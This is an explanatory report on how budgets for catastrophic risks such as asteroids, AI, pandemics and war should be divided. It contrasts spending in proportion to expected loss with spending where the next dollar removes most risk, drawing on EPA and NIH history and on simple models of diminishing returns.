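# Should spending on catastrophic risks be proportional to the estimated risk?

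## The question and the ideas it rests on

Governments, companies and charities spend money to make catastrophes less likely, but they cannot fund everything that might help. They have to divide the money among pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, accidents with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and other dangers. A common view is that spending should be proportional to risk, so that a danger a hundred times larger gets a hundred times the budget. The main alternative is to spend each dollar where it prevents the most harm, which may not be on the largest danger.

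Asteroids and AI make a useful test case. NASA, the US space agency, has a separate budget line for planetary defence, which covers finding dangerous asteroids and learning to push them off course. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) puts that line at $304.2 million, and the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reported that a congressional committee has since proposed $283.7 million for a single asteroid-hunting telescope. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Chevalier (2025) puts the odds of an impact that could bring down civilisation at about 1 in 700,000 a year. Experts' estimates for AI are far higher. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that the economist Jones cites in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the median estimate of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's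 prospects, was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Yet Chevalier observes that Congress and the President kept up planetary defence in the 2026 budgets while reducing government spending on AI risk.

The asteroid figure is a yearly chance and the AI figure is a one-time chance, so comparing them requires a common time span. Jones's baseline for AI is 1% over the next decade or so, well below the survey medians. The asteroid odds for a decade are about 1 in 70,000. Even on Jones's lower figure, the AI risk is about 700 times the asteroid risk. If the two catastrophes would do equal harm, a budget proportional to risk would give AI about $210 billion a year for every $300 million that went to asteroids. Governments may be neglecting AI risk that badly, or something may be wrong with the proportional rule.

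### Expected loss and the two rules

Both ways of dividing the money start from expected loss, which is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would do, both estimated before any spending on prevention. Suppose a country has two hazards. A dam has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year, and a failure would kill 10,000 people, so the expected loss is 100 deaths a year. A volcano has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a great eruption, which would kill 10 million people, so the expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year. The volcano is the larger risk by a factor of ten, although the dam is a hundred times more likely to cause a disaster in any given year.

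In almost every year, neither hazard kills anyone. The same is true of asteroids. In *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, multiplies expected deaths per impact by the frequency of impacts to get an "actuarial" figure, an average over many thousands of quiet years and one ruinous one. The council still considered this an objective way to compare very different risks to within an order of magnitude. By that measure, before systematic searches began, most of the asteroid threat came from the largest and rarest objects. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* that averaging can obscure the possibility of a global disaster, because far more impacts would do only local damage. Someone who thinks the end of civilisation is worse than the sum of the deaths involved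 can still use the formula, but has to add that further harm explicitly.

Under the proportional rule, each risk's share of the budget equals its share of total expected loss. If the imaginary country has $110 million for its two hazards, the volcano gets $100 million and the dam $10 million. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers from April 2025, uses a blunt version of the rule. It argues that a government that spends 8,000 times less on AI alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend) than on its military must also believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller. By the same reasoning, a government that does not believe this ought to change its budget.

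Under the marginal rule, each dollar goes where it removes the most expected loss, so the last dollar spent on each funded risk does equal good. Spending therefore depends on how large a risk is, how readily money reduces it, and how much people already spend on it. A finance minister could think AI and war equally dangerous and still spend 8,000 times less on AI if she believed that more money for alignment would achieve almost nothing. She could also give AI a share of spending many times its share of the risk if she believed that cheap, useful work remained undone. The marginal rule can't produce a budget without estimates of what the money would achieve, whereas the proportional rule needs only the sizes of the risks.

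### What the next dollar does

The marginal rule requires figures for marginal returns, meaning the expected loss removed by one more dollar, rather than the average over all the dollars spent. Suppose the first $10 million for the dam removes 60 of its 100 expected deaths a year, the second $10 million removes 20, and the third removes 5. The average return over the whole $30 million is almost three expected deaths a year removed per million dollars. The return on the last $10 million is only half a death a year per million, which is a much better guide to what a fourth $10 million would do.

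Each further dollar spent on the dam removes less risk than the one before, because engineers mend the worst cracks first. These diminishing returns are also why the marginal rule normally spreads money over several risks. If returns never fell on the risk that a dollar reduces most, every dollar would go to that risk until it was eliminated. Returns need not fall from the first dollar, though, since some projects, such as a telescope for finding asteroids, reduce no risk until they are finished.

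Suppose the government of the imaginary country has split its spending in proportion to risk. Spending another million on evacuation plans for the volcano would reduce expected deaths by half a death a year, while spending it on the dam would reduce them by two. Under the marginal rule, the government would put extra money into the dam until the return there fell to the volcano's level, even though the dam poses only a tenth of the volcano's risk. With different numbers, the extra money would go to the volcano instead, which might then receive even more than its proportional share.

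### Which risk should a budget follow?

The proportional rule is ambiguous because "risk" could mean either the expected loss with no spending at all or the residual risk, which is the expected loss that remains after the spending so far.

Astronomers have estimated both for asteroids. The planetary scientist Clark Chapman called them the "overall hazard" and the "residual hazard" (quoted by the charity evaluator GiveWell, 2013). The overall hazard was about 1,000 deaths a year. By 2003, NASA was forecasting that surveys would reduce the residual hazard to about 150 by 2008, and the National Research Council's 2010 estimate was 91. As the surveys progressed, a budget proportional to the residual hazard would have fallen by about nine-tenths, while one proportional to the overall hazard would have stayed the same.

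The odds of 1 in 700,000 a year belong to the first reading, since they describe how often asteroids about a kilometre across hit the Earth, whether or not anyone has found them. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023), astronomers have found about 95% of the objects larger than a kilometre, and none of them is a current threat. If the undiscovered 5% are as likely to hit as the others were, the residual odds are about 1 in 14 million a year. The AI risk in the earlier comparison is then about 14,000 times the asteroid risk instead of 700 times. The difference comes entirely from which reading is used, and the phrase "in proportion to the risk" doesn't specify one. It is not always obvious which reading a published number reflects. Nugent and colleagues give the chance of an impact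 by any object over 140 metres as about 9 in 100,000 a year, and mention separately that one could argue discoveries have already "retired" 38% to 55% of that risk.

The choice also affects how to divide money within a single risk. In the passage that GiveWell quotes, impacts too small to have global effects make up less than a tenth of the overall hazard but nearly half of the residual hazard, because surveys had found more of the big asteroids than of the small ones. A planetary defence office that spent in proportion to the hazard would give smaller asteroids less than a tenth of its budget if it used the overall figure, and nearly half if it used the residual one.

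On the second reading, the more a programme reduces its risk, the less money it gets afterwards. Suppose the $10 million spent on the dam has cut its expected deaths by 60 a year, the $100 million spent on the volcano has cut its expected deaths by 100 a year, and both improvements last. The residual risks are now 40 and 900 deaths a year. If the government divides another $110 million in proportion to these, the dam gets less than $5 million, even though the next million would still do four times as much good there as at the volcano. The first reading avoids this problem, but it ignores all reductions in risk, so the dam would still get $10 million from every such budget after its engineers had made it perfectly safe.

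Even the "original" risk is harder to define for asteroids than for the dam. Repairing the dam makes it less likely to fail, but surveying asteroids does not change their courses, and each one either will or will not hit the Earth in a given period. The National Research Council compares surveying to looking both ways before crossing the street, which does not affect the traffic but tells a person when to move. The fall from 1,000 expected deaths to 91 therefore came almost entirely from learning that particular asteroids would miss. That knowledge was still worth having, since an asteroid on a collision course would have required years of preparation.

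### The value of a statistical life

Governments compare expected deaths with the cost of preventing them by using the value of a statistical life, the sum at which they value preventing one expected death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example. If 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This value applies to small changes in risk, and the agency cautions against reading it as what a person would pay to avoid certain death. The US Department of Transportation adjusts the figure in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) for prices and incomes, and the figure for 2025 is $14.2 million.

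Agencies do not apply the method everywhere. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain. Robinson replies in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* that leaving out an uncertain benefit gives the false impression that it is zero. The same difficulty is more severe for catastrophes that have never happened.

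### Three questions about a budget

People who argue about spending on catastrophic risks may be asking how much a society should spend on all of them together, how it should divide that sum among them, or whether an existing division is a mistake. A correct answer to one of these questions may not help answer the others.

Jones estimates how much to spend in total, though only on the risk from AI. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. The $100,000 is the most that each person would pay to remove the risk entirely, not the best amount to spend, because spending may remove only part of the risk, or none. After adjusting for how effective the spending is, Jones still finds that it is worth spending at least 1% of national output a year in most of the cases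 he models. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk of extinction with a poor technology for reducing it.

Chevalier thinks the starting point is less secure than it sounds. Jones has to assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of losing each person, but people's willingness to pay to avoid extinction may be different. A country that prevents extinction also shares the benefit with everyone else, whereas it keeps most of the benefit of safer roads. Applying the EPA's value to extinction is also a stretch, since the regulations it is used for typically change a person's risk of dying by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year.

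Much of this dispute stops mattering once the total is fixed. If deaths are the only harm counted, raising the value of a statistical life from $10 million to $14.2 million makes every risk 42% more costly. It doesn't change each risk's share of the expected loss or the ranking of where the next dollar does the most good. Even if Jones is right about AI and ordinary consumption, that doesn't show whether the next dollar for safety should go to AI or to pandemics. This report is mainly about how to divide a given sum and whether an existing division is a mistake. It discusses the total only where the total changes the answer to one of those questions.

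A critic who calls the current division of spending a mistake needs a rule for dividing it and the facts that rule requires. Under the proportional rule, the sizes of the risks and of the budgets are enough, once it is clear which risk the budget should follow. The marginal rule requires an estimate of what the next dollar would do in each area, which can't be inferred from a lopsided budget. Chevalier notes that the technology for dealing with asteroids is better and more clearly defined than anything available against AI, which could justify some of the gap in spending between the two. She also suggests reasons for low spending on extinction risks that would not justify it, namely that the public finds small and uncertain probabilities hard to judge and that each country would rather another one paid.

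## The case for budgets that follow risk, and how it fared in practice

Outsiders can easily check whether a government follows the proportional rule, because they need only the sizes of the risks and the budgets. The marginal rule requires extra estimates, which usually come from the agencies that would receive the money. A coastguard that wants new boats, for example, has an incentive to overestimate how many people they would save. Agencies can also exaggerate the size of a risk, but insurers and academics can estimate that without knowing much about the agencies' plans.

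The rule also treats potential victims alike. In the imaginary country with the dam and the volcano, a proportional division of $110 million comes to $100,000 for each expected death from either hazard. Under the marginal rule, the people below the volcano might get nothing because they are expensive to protect. A government arguably owes them some effort even if the same money would save more lives at the dam. But equal spending doesn't guarantee equal protection. If the evacuation plans for the volcano don't work, the people there are as exposed as before, and the money could have saved others.

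A budget tied to estimates of risk would also be steadier than one tied to public alarm. In 1988, 38% of Americans told the polling firm Roper that oil spills were a "very serious" environmental problem. By 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez had run aground in Alaska, the figure was 60%, although experts considered oil spills a fairly low risk. *Setting Environmental Priorities*, a 1991 issue of EPA Journal on whether the EPA should choose its work by risk, includes these polls. In it, William Reilly, then head of the agency, complained about press attention to the "pollutant of the week". Under a proportional rule, lobbyists would have to change the estimates before they could change the budget, which is harder than starting a scare, though not impossible.

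### Consistency between beliefs and budgets

*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* adds an argument from consistency. Its author, Knight Lee, compares about $800 billion a year of US military spending with $0.1 billion for AI safety, a ratio of 8,000 to 1. Lee assumes that the military risk to a powerful country is at most an 8% chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. A risk 8,000 times smaller would be a 0.001% chance, but the forecasts Lee cites for an AI catastrophe run from about 2% to 12%. Lee adds that disagreeing with the forecasters isn't enough to justify an estimate as low as 0.001%. A sceptic who sees even a 1 in 2,000 chance that further study would raise their estimate to 2% should already put the risk at 0.001% or more.

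This is a good argument against anyone who defends the budget by calling the risk negligible. But a government might still doubt that more money would achieve anything, or hope that other countries will pay. Lee addresses the doubt in a footnote by assuming that spending 10% more on either danger would reduce it by a similar percentage. Ten per cent more is $80 billion for the military and $10 million for AI safety. If the two risks were equally large, a dollar for AI safety would then do 8,000 times as much good as a dollar for the military. The letter's conclusion therefore depends on how much good an extra dollar does, and the marginal rule would lead to the same conclusion if the footnote's assumption were true.

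Readers who commented on the letter questioned this assumption. One pointed out that armies know what to buy, whereas it is unclear how anyone would buy AI safety. Another said that only concrete plans translate into a budget. Lee replied that a country whose enemies had invented unstoppable drone swarms would not cut its defence budget just because its generals had no answer yet. Lee also argued that if there is a 50% chance that 10% more spending would cut the risk by 10%, the expected cut is at least 5%. The arithmetic is right, so doubt about whether spending works can't by itself justify a budget thousands of times smaller. However, nothing in the letter supports the 50% figure, and a government that put the chance at 1% would have reason to spend far less.

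### Less money for the worst events

The proportional rule can imply spending less on extreme catastrophes, though people who want to spend more on them sometimes appeal to it. Suppose the chance of a war killing more than x people is proportional to x^(−α), where the tail index α measures how quickly wars become rarer as they become deadlier. The probability density at x is then proportional to x^(−α−1). Multiplying this by x deaths shows that expected deaths from wars of that size, and therefore spending under the rule, are proportional to x^(−α). Estimates of α for wars average about 1.6. At that value, wars 1,000 times as deadly would get about 1/63,000 as much money.

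That figure compares equally narrow bands of death tolls, such as wars that kill 10,000 to 10,001 people and wars that kill 10,000,000 to 10,000,001. A defence ministry would more naturally compare wars that kill 10,000 to 20,000 people with wars that kill 10 million to 20 million. The second band is 1,000 times as wide as the first, and expected deaths in bands of this kind are proportional to x^(1−α). The larger wars would then get about 1/63 as much money as the smaller ones, which is 1,000 times what the first calculation gives them.

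So although governments spend less on the most severe wars than on smaller ones, this doesn't show that they neglect the most severe ones, even by the proportional rule. The result requires α to be above 1. If α is below 1, expected deaths rise with severity, as they did for asteroids before the surveys, when the largest objects posed most of the threat. The calculation also counts only deaths, so it leaves out any further harm from the end of civilisation.

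### "Worst first" at the Environmental Protection Agency

In the late 1980s the EPA began trying to make its budget follow risk. Congress had given it about a dozen major laws to carry out, mostly in response to whatever was alarming people at the time, and in 1984 it added large new duties on hazardous waste. Al Alm, then the agency's deputy administrator, had to find the money for them. He recalled in EPA Journal that the agency had no process for choosing which programmes to cut, so he asked the policy staff to study how to set priorities by risk.

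The agency's senior managers then ranked 31 environmental problems by four kinds of harm: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and welfare losses such as property damage. Their report, *Unfinished Business* (1987), concluded that the EPA's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the estimated risks. The EPA spent little on indoor air pollution, radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground) and the thinning of the ozone layer, which ranked high, and a great deal on abandoned hazardous waste sites, which ranked lower.

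Alm thought the report had little effect on the agency's priorities. Reilly took it more seriously when he became administrator in 1989, and asked the EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, to check the rankings. In *Reducing Risk* (1990), the board endorsed the approach and urged the EPA to reflect risk in its plans and budget. It placed habitat destruction, species loss, ozone depletion and climate change among the highest ecological risks, and oil spills among the lowest.

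The policy became known as "worst first", which suggests spending on the largest risk until it has been dealt with, then moving to the next. A proportional budget would instead give every risk a share. The board's first recommendation was that the EPA target the greatest opportunities to reduce risk, which is close to the marginal rule. Supporters switched between these ideas without much noticing. Senator Steve Symms compared tackling the highest risk first to paying off the loan with the highest interest rate. That comparison supports the marginal rule, because the reason to pay off that loan first is that each dollar repaid saves the most interest, however small the loan.

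The rankings also covered only residual risk, so a hazard could rank low because an expensive programme was controlling it. Cutting that programme because the hazard ranked low might do a lot of harm.

*Not by Risk Alone*, a 1992 Yale Law Journal article by Shifrin, describes an attempt in Congress to tie research spending to risk. In 1991, a House committee adopted an amendment by Representatives Don Ritter and Dick Zimmer to an environmental research bill. The amendment would have required the EPA to identify at least ten research issues connected with the highest risks to health and the environment, and to plan its research budget around them. It did not become law.

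### What the critics said

Many of the critics thought the science was too weak to base a budget on. Warner North, a risk analyst who favoured making risk estimates, warned in EPA Journal that the EPA's cancer figures were upper limits extrapolated from high doses in animals, and that the true risk might be zero. Estimates of road deaths, by contrast, come from counting actual deaths. Shifrin noticed that the Science Advisory Board's health experts had avoided ranking risks by size and had instead listed the ones with the best evidence.

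The problem is worse for research, since one of its purposes is to discover unknown risks. Chemists invented chlorofluorocarbons in the 1930s, and by 1974, when scientists first suspected that these chemicals damaged the ozone layer, factories were making more than 800,000 tonnes a year. Until then, a research budget proportional to known risks would have included no money to study the damage.

Even with perfect data, someone has to decide how different harms compare. Senator David Durenberger asked how the agency could weigh lung cancer in a retired petrochemical worker against brain damage in a child with lead poisoning. The board had recommended giving ecosystems as much importance as human health. Durenberger took this to mean equal funding and called it "a stab in the dark", no more expert than a neighbour's guess.

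The ranking also left out the cost of remedies. Alm, who supported it, said that managers would have to compare how far each risk could be reduced, because a moderately high risk might be cheap to reduce and a higher one much more expensive. Shifrin quotes White House budget office estimates that safety standards for underground construction cost $100,000 per death prevented, while proposed landfill standards would cost $19.1 billion. In that pair the larger risk was also cheaper to reduce, so "worst first" would have given the right order, but a ranking by size doesn't show when this will be the case. A ranking also treats hazards separately when one measure might reduce several of them, a fault that the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox has examined.

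Shifrin also worried about programmes too small to work. For 1991 the EPA requested $11.3 million for research on preventing pollution, less than the cost of cleaning up a single failed recycling plant. A proportional budget would make such programmes more common, since it gives every small risk a small sum whether or not it is enough to achieve anything.

Other objections concerned fairness. Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up abandoned hazardous waste sites, protects relatively few people from risks that others imposed on them. Some advocates of risk-based budgets wanted to give it lower priority because it looks wasteful when programmes are compared by total deaths. Durenberger thought the public supported it because it was fair and because people might drink groundwater polluted now generations later. He also doubted that cutting it would help anyone else. Congress had paid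 for Superfund with a new tax on chemicals, and he saw no reason to think the money would otherwise have gone to protecting the ozone layer. That is a fair point about long-run politics, but the EPA still had to divide a limited budget each year.

### What became of the idea

Resources for the Future, a research organisation in Washington, held a conference on the dispute in November 1992. More than a third of the resulting book, *Worst Things First?*, covers three alternatives to the EPA's approach. The book shows that quantitative risk assessment is poorly suited to fine-tuning policy, and that political resistance to setting environmental priorities by risk alone is strong.

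By then much of the work had moved to the states. In *A focus on risk*, Minard describes the project he directed in Vermont. In an informal survey, Vermonters were most worried about contaminated drinking water and least worried about indoor air pollution and radon. A committee of 20 citizens spent a year studying the evidence and ranked indoor air pollution and radon among the state's highest risks, with drinking water somewhere in the middle. Vermont's budget was much closer to the survey than to the committee's ranking.

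Minard reviewed the state projects in the magazine Resources in January 1996 and called the results mixed. Washington State's Department of Ecology had used its findings to choose the budget cuts that would do the least damage, which was better than cutting everything equally. Nationally, the EPA's most expensive programmes still dealt mainly with the hazards the public feared most. The states had also given up on a single measure of risk. Vermont's economists were rarely willing to add up their estimates of damage, and the citizens' committee judged effects on quality of life by seven criteria, including fairness, aesthetics and peace of mind.

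Nobody adopted a proportional budget, so these projects provide little evidence of how well one would have worked. The rankings did help people see what they were neglecting. But a formula can turn seven criteria into shares of a budget only after someone decides how much each criterion counts.

### Medical research and the burden of disease

Medical research comes closer to having a common measure. Health economists count disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, which combine the years of life lost to early death with the years lived with a disability, weighted by its severity. Researchers can then compare the burden of each disease with what the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, spends on it.

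Gross, Anderson and Powe (1999) compared 1996 NIH funding for 29 conditions with measures of disease burden. How common a disease was had no relationship with its funding, and deaths had only a weak one. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) were the best predictor, explaining 39% of the variation in funding between diseases (a correlation of about 0.6). Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2006 funding in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (2011) and found that this figure had fallen to 33%, even though Congress and its advisers had pressed the NIH to pay more attention to burden.

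Funding can correlate perfectly with disease burden without being proportional to it. In Gillum and colleagues' data, a disease with twice the burden of another got 37% more money on average, when proportional funding would have given it 100% more. At that rate, a disease with ten times the burden would get less than three times the money. AIDS accounted for about 2% of the DALYs from the 29 conditions but 24% of the funding, while depression accounted for about 17% of the DALYs and 3% of the funding. If the NIH had divided the $11.9 billion in proportion to burden, AIDS research would have received about $250 million instead of $2.9 billion, and depression research about $2 billion instead of $335 million.

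In the most recent update, *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens*, Carter and Gevorkian (2024) found a much lower correlation. Burden explained less than 3% of the variation in funding across 27 diseases between 1994 and 2019. When they left out AIDS, the average share explained by disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) rose to about 13%. But *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* (2022), which covers 38 categories of disease, found that burden explained 31% of the variation in 2017.

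Much of this disagreement is about method. Gillum and colleagues used logarithms, which reduce the influence of extreme cases, whereas Carter and Gevorkian used plain percentages, so AIDS dominated their results. For the 2006 funding figures that both papers use, one method gives 33% and the other almost nothing. The newest paper therefore doesn't show that the NIH has stopped paying attention to burden, but by either method its spending is far from proportional to burden.

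Carter and Gevorkian call this inefficient. It is inefficient only if proportional spending would have done more good, which a correlation can't show. Current burden, like the EPA's residual risks, can also be low because earlier efforts worked. By 2004 the burden of AIDS in the United States was low partly because research had already produced effective drugs.

### Fair shares and ripe diseases

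The philosophers James Flory and Philip Kitcher defended something close to the proportional rule in *Global Health and the Scientific Research Agenda* (2004). Under their fair-share principle, each disease's share of the world's research money should match its share of the suffering caused by all diseases. The principle would move a great deal of money to research on the diseases of poor countries, which drug companies have little commercial reason to study.

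The usual reply is that research is more likely to make progress on some diseases than on others. One disease may have several promising leads while another, with more patients, has none. A funder who ignores this will pay for weak projects on the second and turn down strong ones on the first. Research on one disease can also help people with another. Carter and Gevorkian point out that drugs for HIV led to similar treatments for hepatitis C, so the burden of HIV alone understates the value of the research. They also report that after Congress sharply increased funding for Alzheimer's disease in 2016, the NIH's staff struggled with the workload, and some researchers added references to Alzheimer's to grants that had little to do with it.

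However, ripeness is partly a product of past funding. A field that has been funded for decades has trained people, laboratories and half-finished projects that make the next grant look promising, while an unfunded field lacks these and so looks unpromising. Carter and Gevorkian suspect that inertia of this kind, along with the preferences of influential staff, keeps money going to established programmes after the disease burden has shifted. This is a good reason to treat a very low share of funding as a warning, and to pay for exploratory work before deciding that a disease is intractable. It is a weaker reason to divide the whole budget by suffering, because the exploratory work gives the funder evidence of how tractable each disease is, and the fair-share principle makes no use of that evidence.

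### What the public thinks deserves money

The EPA's reformers assumed that people wanted the wrong priorities because they misjudged the risks. Friedman tested this assumption on a much wider range of dangers in *Priorities for Preventive Action*. He surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 risks, including all 69 that killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015 and others, such as nuclear war, that could kill many more. Each person compared 60 pairs of risks, judging, for example, which killed more Americans or which the government should spend more to reduce. Friedman then scored each risk by how often people chose it.

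The public knew roughly which risks were deadlier. Perceived and actual deaths correlated at 0.82, and people identified the deadlier risk in 72% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well. But the method shows only whether people put risks in the right order. Someone could know that heart disease kills more people than terrorism without knowing that the difference is several thousandfold.

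Perceived harm alone explained only a third of the variation in which risks people wanted the government to spend money on. Value judgments about how unfair a risk is to its victims and how far the government is responsible for protecting people from it explained much more. When Friedman considered all the ratings together, an increase in perceived unfairness was associated with almost four times as large a rise in priority as an equal increase in perceived harm. Terrorism ranked only 51st for harm but third for spending, because people considered it the second most unfair risk and the government's second greatest responsibility.

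People gave nearly the same answers when Friedman asked where an extra $1 billion should go (a correlation of 0.95 across risks). He takes this as evidence that they didn't support counterterrorism merely because large budgets keep the danger low. It may also mean that they don't separate how much a risk deserves in total from where more money would help, a distinction the marginal rule depends on. Friedman did not measure beliefs about cost-effectiveness, because he thought them almost impossible to separate from the priorities themselves. The results are also correlational, so some people may have called a risk unfair because they already wanted money spent on it.

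### Do these values justify disproportion?

The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued that society rightly spends more on small risks that outrage people than on larger ones that don't. He observed in EPA Journal that terrorists killed and injured nobody in the United States between 1987 and 1989, while lightning killed more than 200 people. Americans still worried more about terrorism, and he considered this reasonable because terrorism, unlike lightning, violates the principles on which people live together.

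If being murdered is worse than dying by accident, the estimate of harm should include that difference, and a budget that reflects it is still proportional to the risk. But whoever makes the estimate has to decide how much worse murder is. According to Friedman, the US government spends over $100 billion a year fighting terrorism. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death, that spending would have to prevent about 7,000 deaths a year to be worth the cost, more than twice the number who died in the attacks of September 11, 2001. If each killing by terrorists counted as ten ordinary deaths, it would have to prevent about 700. Even with that extra weight, someone still has to show that the spending prevents that many.

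Judgments about the government's responsibility are an even weaker basis for setting budgets. They may justify having the state deal with a danger instead of leaving it to individuals, but they don't determine how much it should spend. Friedman's respondents seem to have understood this, since they ranked nuclear war first for government responsibility but only 21st for spending.

Some judgments about victims are also hard to defend when stated openly. Friedman notes that people who died in the crack cocaine epidemic of the 1980s received much less public sympathy than people who die from opioids now. Sympathy that depends on who the victims are can explain a budget without justifying it. Vermont's committee took a sensible precaution against this by writing down what it meant by fairness and applying the same test to every problem. Its ranking still differed greatly from the public's, so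 some of that gap probably did come from a lack of information. Radon is a more obscure danger than most of those in Friedman's survey.

These arguments don't support a budget that favours asteroids over AI. Nobody is to blame for an asteroid, and Sagoff thought natural dangers arouse little resentment for that reason. An AI catastrophe would result from decisions by companies and governments, and most of its victims would never have agreed to the risk. If fairness justifies departing from proportional spending here, it justifies giving AI more than its proportional share.

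## Where the next dollar removes the most risk

Al Alm warned that ranking risks by size leaves out how far money can reduce each one. The marginal rule accounts for this, but the best division of money also depends on how quickly returns fall as spending rises. The rule produces a proportional budget only under certain conditions.

### Equal returns on the last dollar

Suppose a country has $100 million a year to divide between an earthquake fault, with an expected loss of 1,000 deaths a year, and a chemical plant, with an expected loss of 10. Under the proportional rule, the country would spend about $99 million on the fault and $1 million on the plant.

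As with the dam and the volcano, the government can save more people by moving money to whichever place gets more from its last dollar. Because returns diminish, each transfer gains less than the one before, and transfers stop helping once the last dollar does equal good in both places. The same is true for any number of risks, since the government can gain by moving money between any two funded risks where the last dollar does unequal good.

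In symbols, let B_A(x) be the expected loss that spending x removes from risk A, and let B_A′(x) be the slope of that curve, which is the marginal return. At the best division, all funded risks have the same marginal return, m:

B_A′(x_A) = B_B′(x_B) = m

A risk gets nothing if even its first dollar would remove less than m. The government needs to know only the marginal returns at the current division of spending to decide which way to move money, but it needs the return curves to decide how much to move.

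Some charitable funders work this way. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how her employer, a large US funder, divides its money for global health. Her example is a donor choosing between malaria in Africa and childhood cancer in the United States. In 2019 malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa, while cancers killed about 7,420 in all high-income countries. A year's preventive malaria drugs cost only $5 to $6.50 per child. The donor would pay for the cheapest ways of fighting malaria first, then for more expensive ones, and would fund cancer only once a dollar for malaria saved no more children than a dollar for cancer. Oehlsen says no existing philanthropy is big enough to reach that point.

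In practice the funder estimates m and calls the estimate its "bar". Staff estimate the return on the least effective grant they expect to make, and they approve a new grant only if they expect it to do better. If they keep failing to find enough good grants, they lower the bar. A bar of "1,000x" means saving a year of healthy life for every $100.

Open Philanthropy, a funder committed to equal marginal returns, doesn't apply one funding bar to all its grants. It considers human health and income comparable enough to put on a single scale, but not farm animals or the far future. For those it practises "worldview diversification", which means giving each of several plausible moral outlooks a share of the money. It therefore doesn't use marginal returns to choose between preventing malaria and preventing human extinction.

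### Logarithmic returns

Suppose that each doubling of spending removes the same amount of risk, so that going from $1 million to $2 million does as much good as going from $50 million to $100 million. The return curve is then logarithmic:

risk removed = R t ln x

Here R is the expected loss before any spending, x is spending in millions of dollars, and t is tractability. A 1% increase in spending removes about t% of the original risk. The marginal return is R t / x, so it halves when spending doubles.

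Marginal returns are equal when R_A t_A / x_A = R_B t_B / x_B, which makes spending on each risk proportional to R t. If the fault and the plant are equally tractable, t cancels out, and the fault gets $99 million and the plant $1 million, as under the proportional rule. If t is 0.1 for both, another million dollars would prevent about one death a year at either place. If the plant were ten times as tractable as the fault, its budget would rise to $9 million.

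On this curve, a budget should be proportional to the expected loss before any spending, not to the risk that remains afterward, and x is the total spent on reducing that loss, whoever pays. The result also depends on tractability, t, staying constant as spending rises. As *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains, assuming constant tractability amounts to assuming logarithmic returns, and the definition of tractability doesn't require either.

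The formula fails at both extremes. With t at 0.1, it implies that $22 billion would remove the whole risk and that further spending would remove more than all of it. The marginal return also becomes infinite as x approaches zero, so even a trivial risk deserves some money. A more realistic version replaces ln x with ln(1 + x), which makes the return on the first dollar finite. The plant then gets nothing until the total budget passes $99 million. It gets about $10,000 out of $100 million, and $8.9 million out of $1 billion, which is close to its proportional share of $9.9 million. Even with logarithmic returns, then, the proportional rule can be badly wrong for small risks when budgets are tight.

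The proportional rule is also right when the larger risk is made up of many copies of the smaller one, whatever the shape of the curve, provided returns diminish. Suppose the larger risk comes from 100 plants identical to the one in the example. Each plant should get the same amount, so the 100 plants together should get 100 times as much as the single plant. The same holds whenever the cost of removing a given share of a risk grows in proportion to the size of the risk, as it roughly does for road safety in a large county and a small one. It doesn't hold for many catastrophes; for example, a telescope that finds asteroids costs the same whether four billion or eight billion people live on Earth.

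### Steeper and flatter curves

Logarithmic returns belong to a wider family of power curves, on which the marginal return is R x^(−n) and the exponent n sets how quickly it falls. Doubling the spending cuts the marginal return by 50% if n is 1 (the logarithmic case), by 75% if n is 2, and by only 23% if n is 0.375.

Setting the marginal returns equal gives

x_A / x_B = (R_A / R_B)^(1/n)

With equal spending, a dollar does 100 times as much good at the fault as at the plant. When n is 2, the government has to spend only ten times as much on the fault to cancel that advantage, so the fault gets about $91 million and the plant $9 million. When n is 0.375, it has to spend about 215,000 times as much on the fault, which leaves the plant about $460. (Both curves need the same small multiplier to stop them removing more than the whole risk, but this doesn't affect the division.)

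Large risks should therefore get less than their proportional share when returns diminish faster than on a logarithmic curve, and more when they diminish more slowly. In the medical research figures from Gillum and colleagues, a disease with twice the burden of another got 37% more money on average. If all diseases were equally tractable, that pattern would be ideal for a power curve with n of about 2.2. Nobody has shown that medical research has a curve that steep, and the pattern can't explain the huge sums for AIDS or the small ones for depression. Still, giving large burdens less than a proportional share isn't wasteful in itself.

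### Removing a share of what remains

Some measures remove a roughly constant share of whatever risk is left. Suppose each million dollars removes about 5% of the remaining risk, at the fault or at the plant. The residual risk after spending x is R e^(−kx), with k = 0.05, and the marginal return is kR e^(−kx). Setting this equal to m and solving for x gives the best budget for each risk:

x = (1/k) ln(kR / m)

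If kR is below m, the risk gets no funding. Unlike a pure logarithmic or power curve, this one has a finite return on the first dollar, so some risks can be too small to fund.

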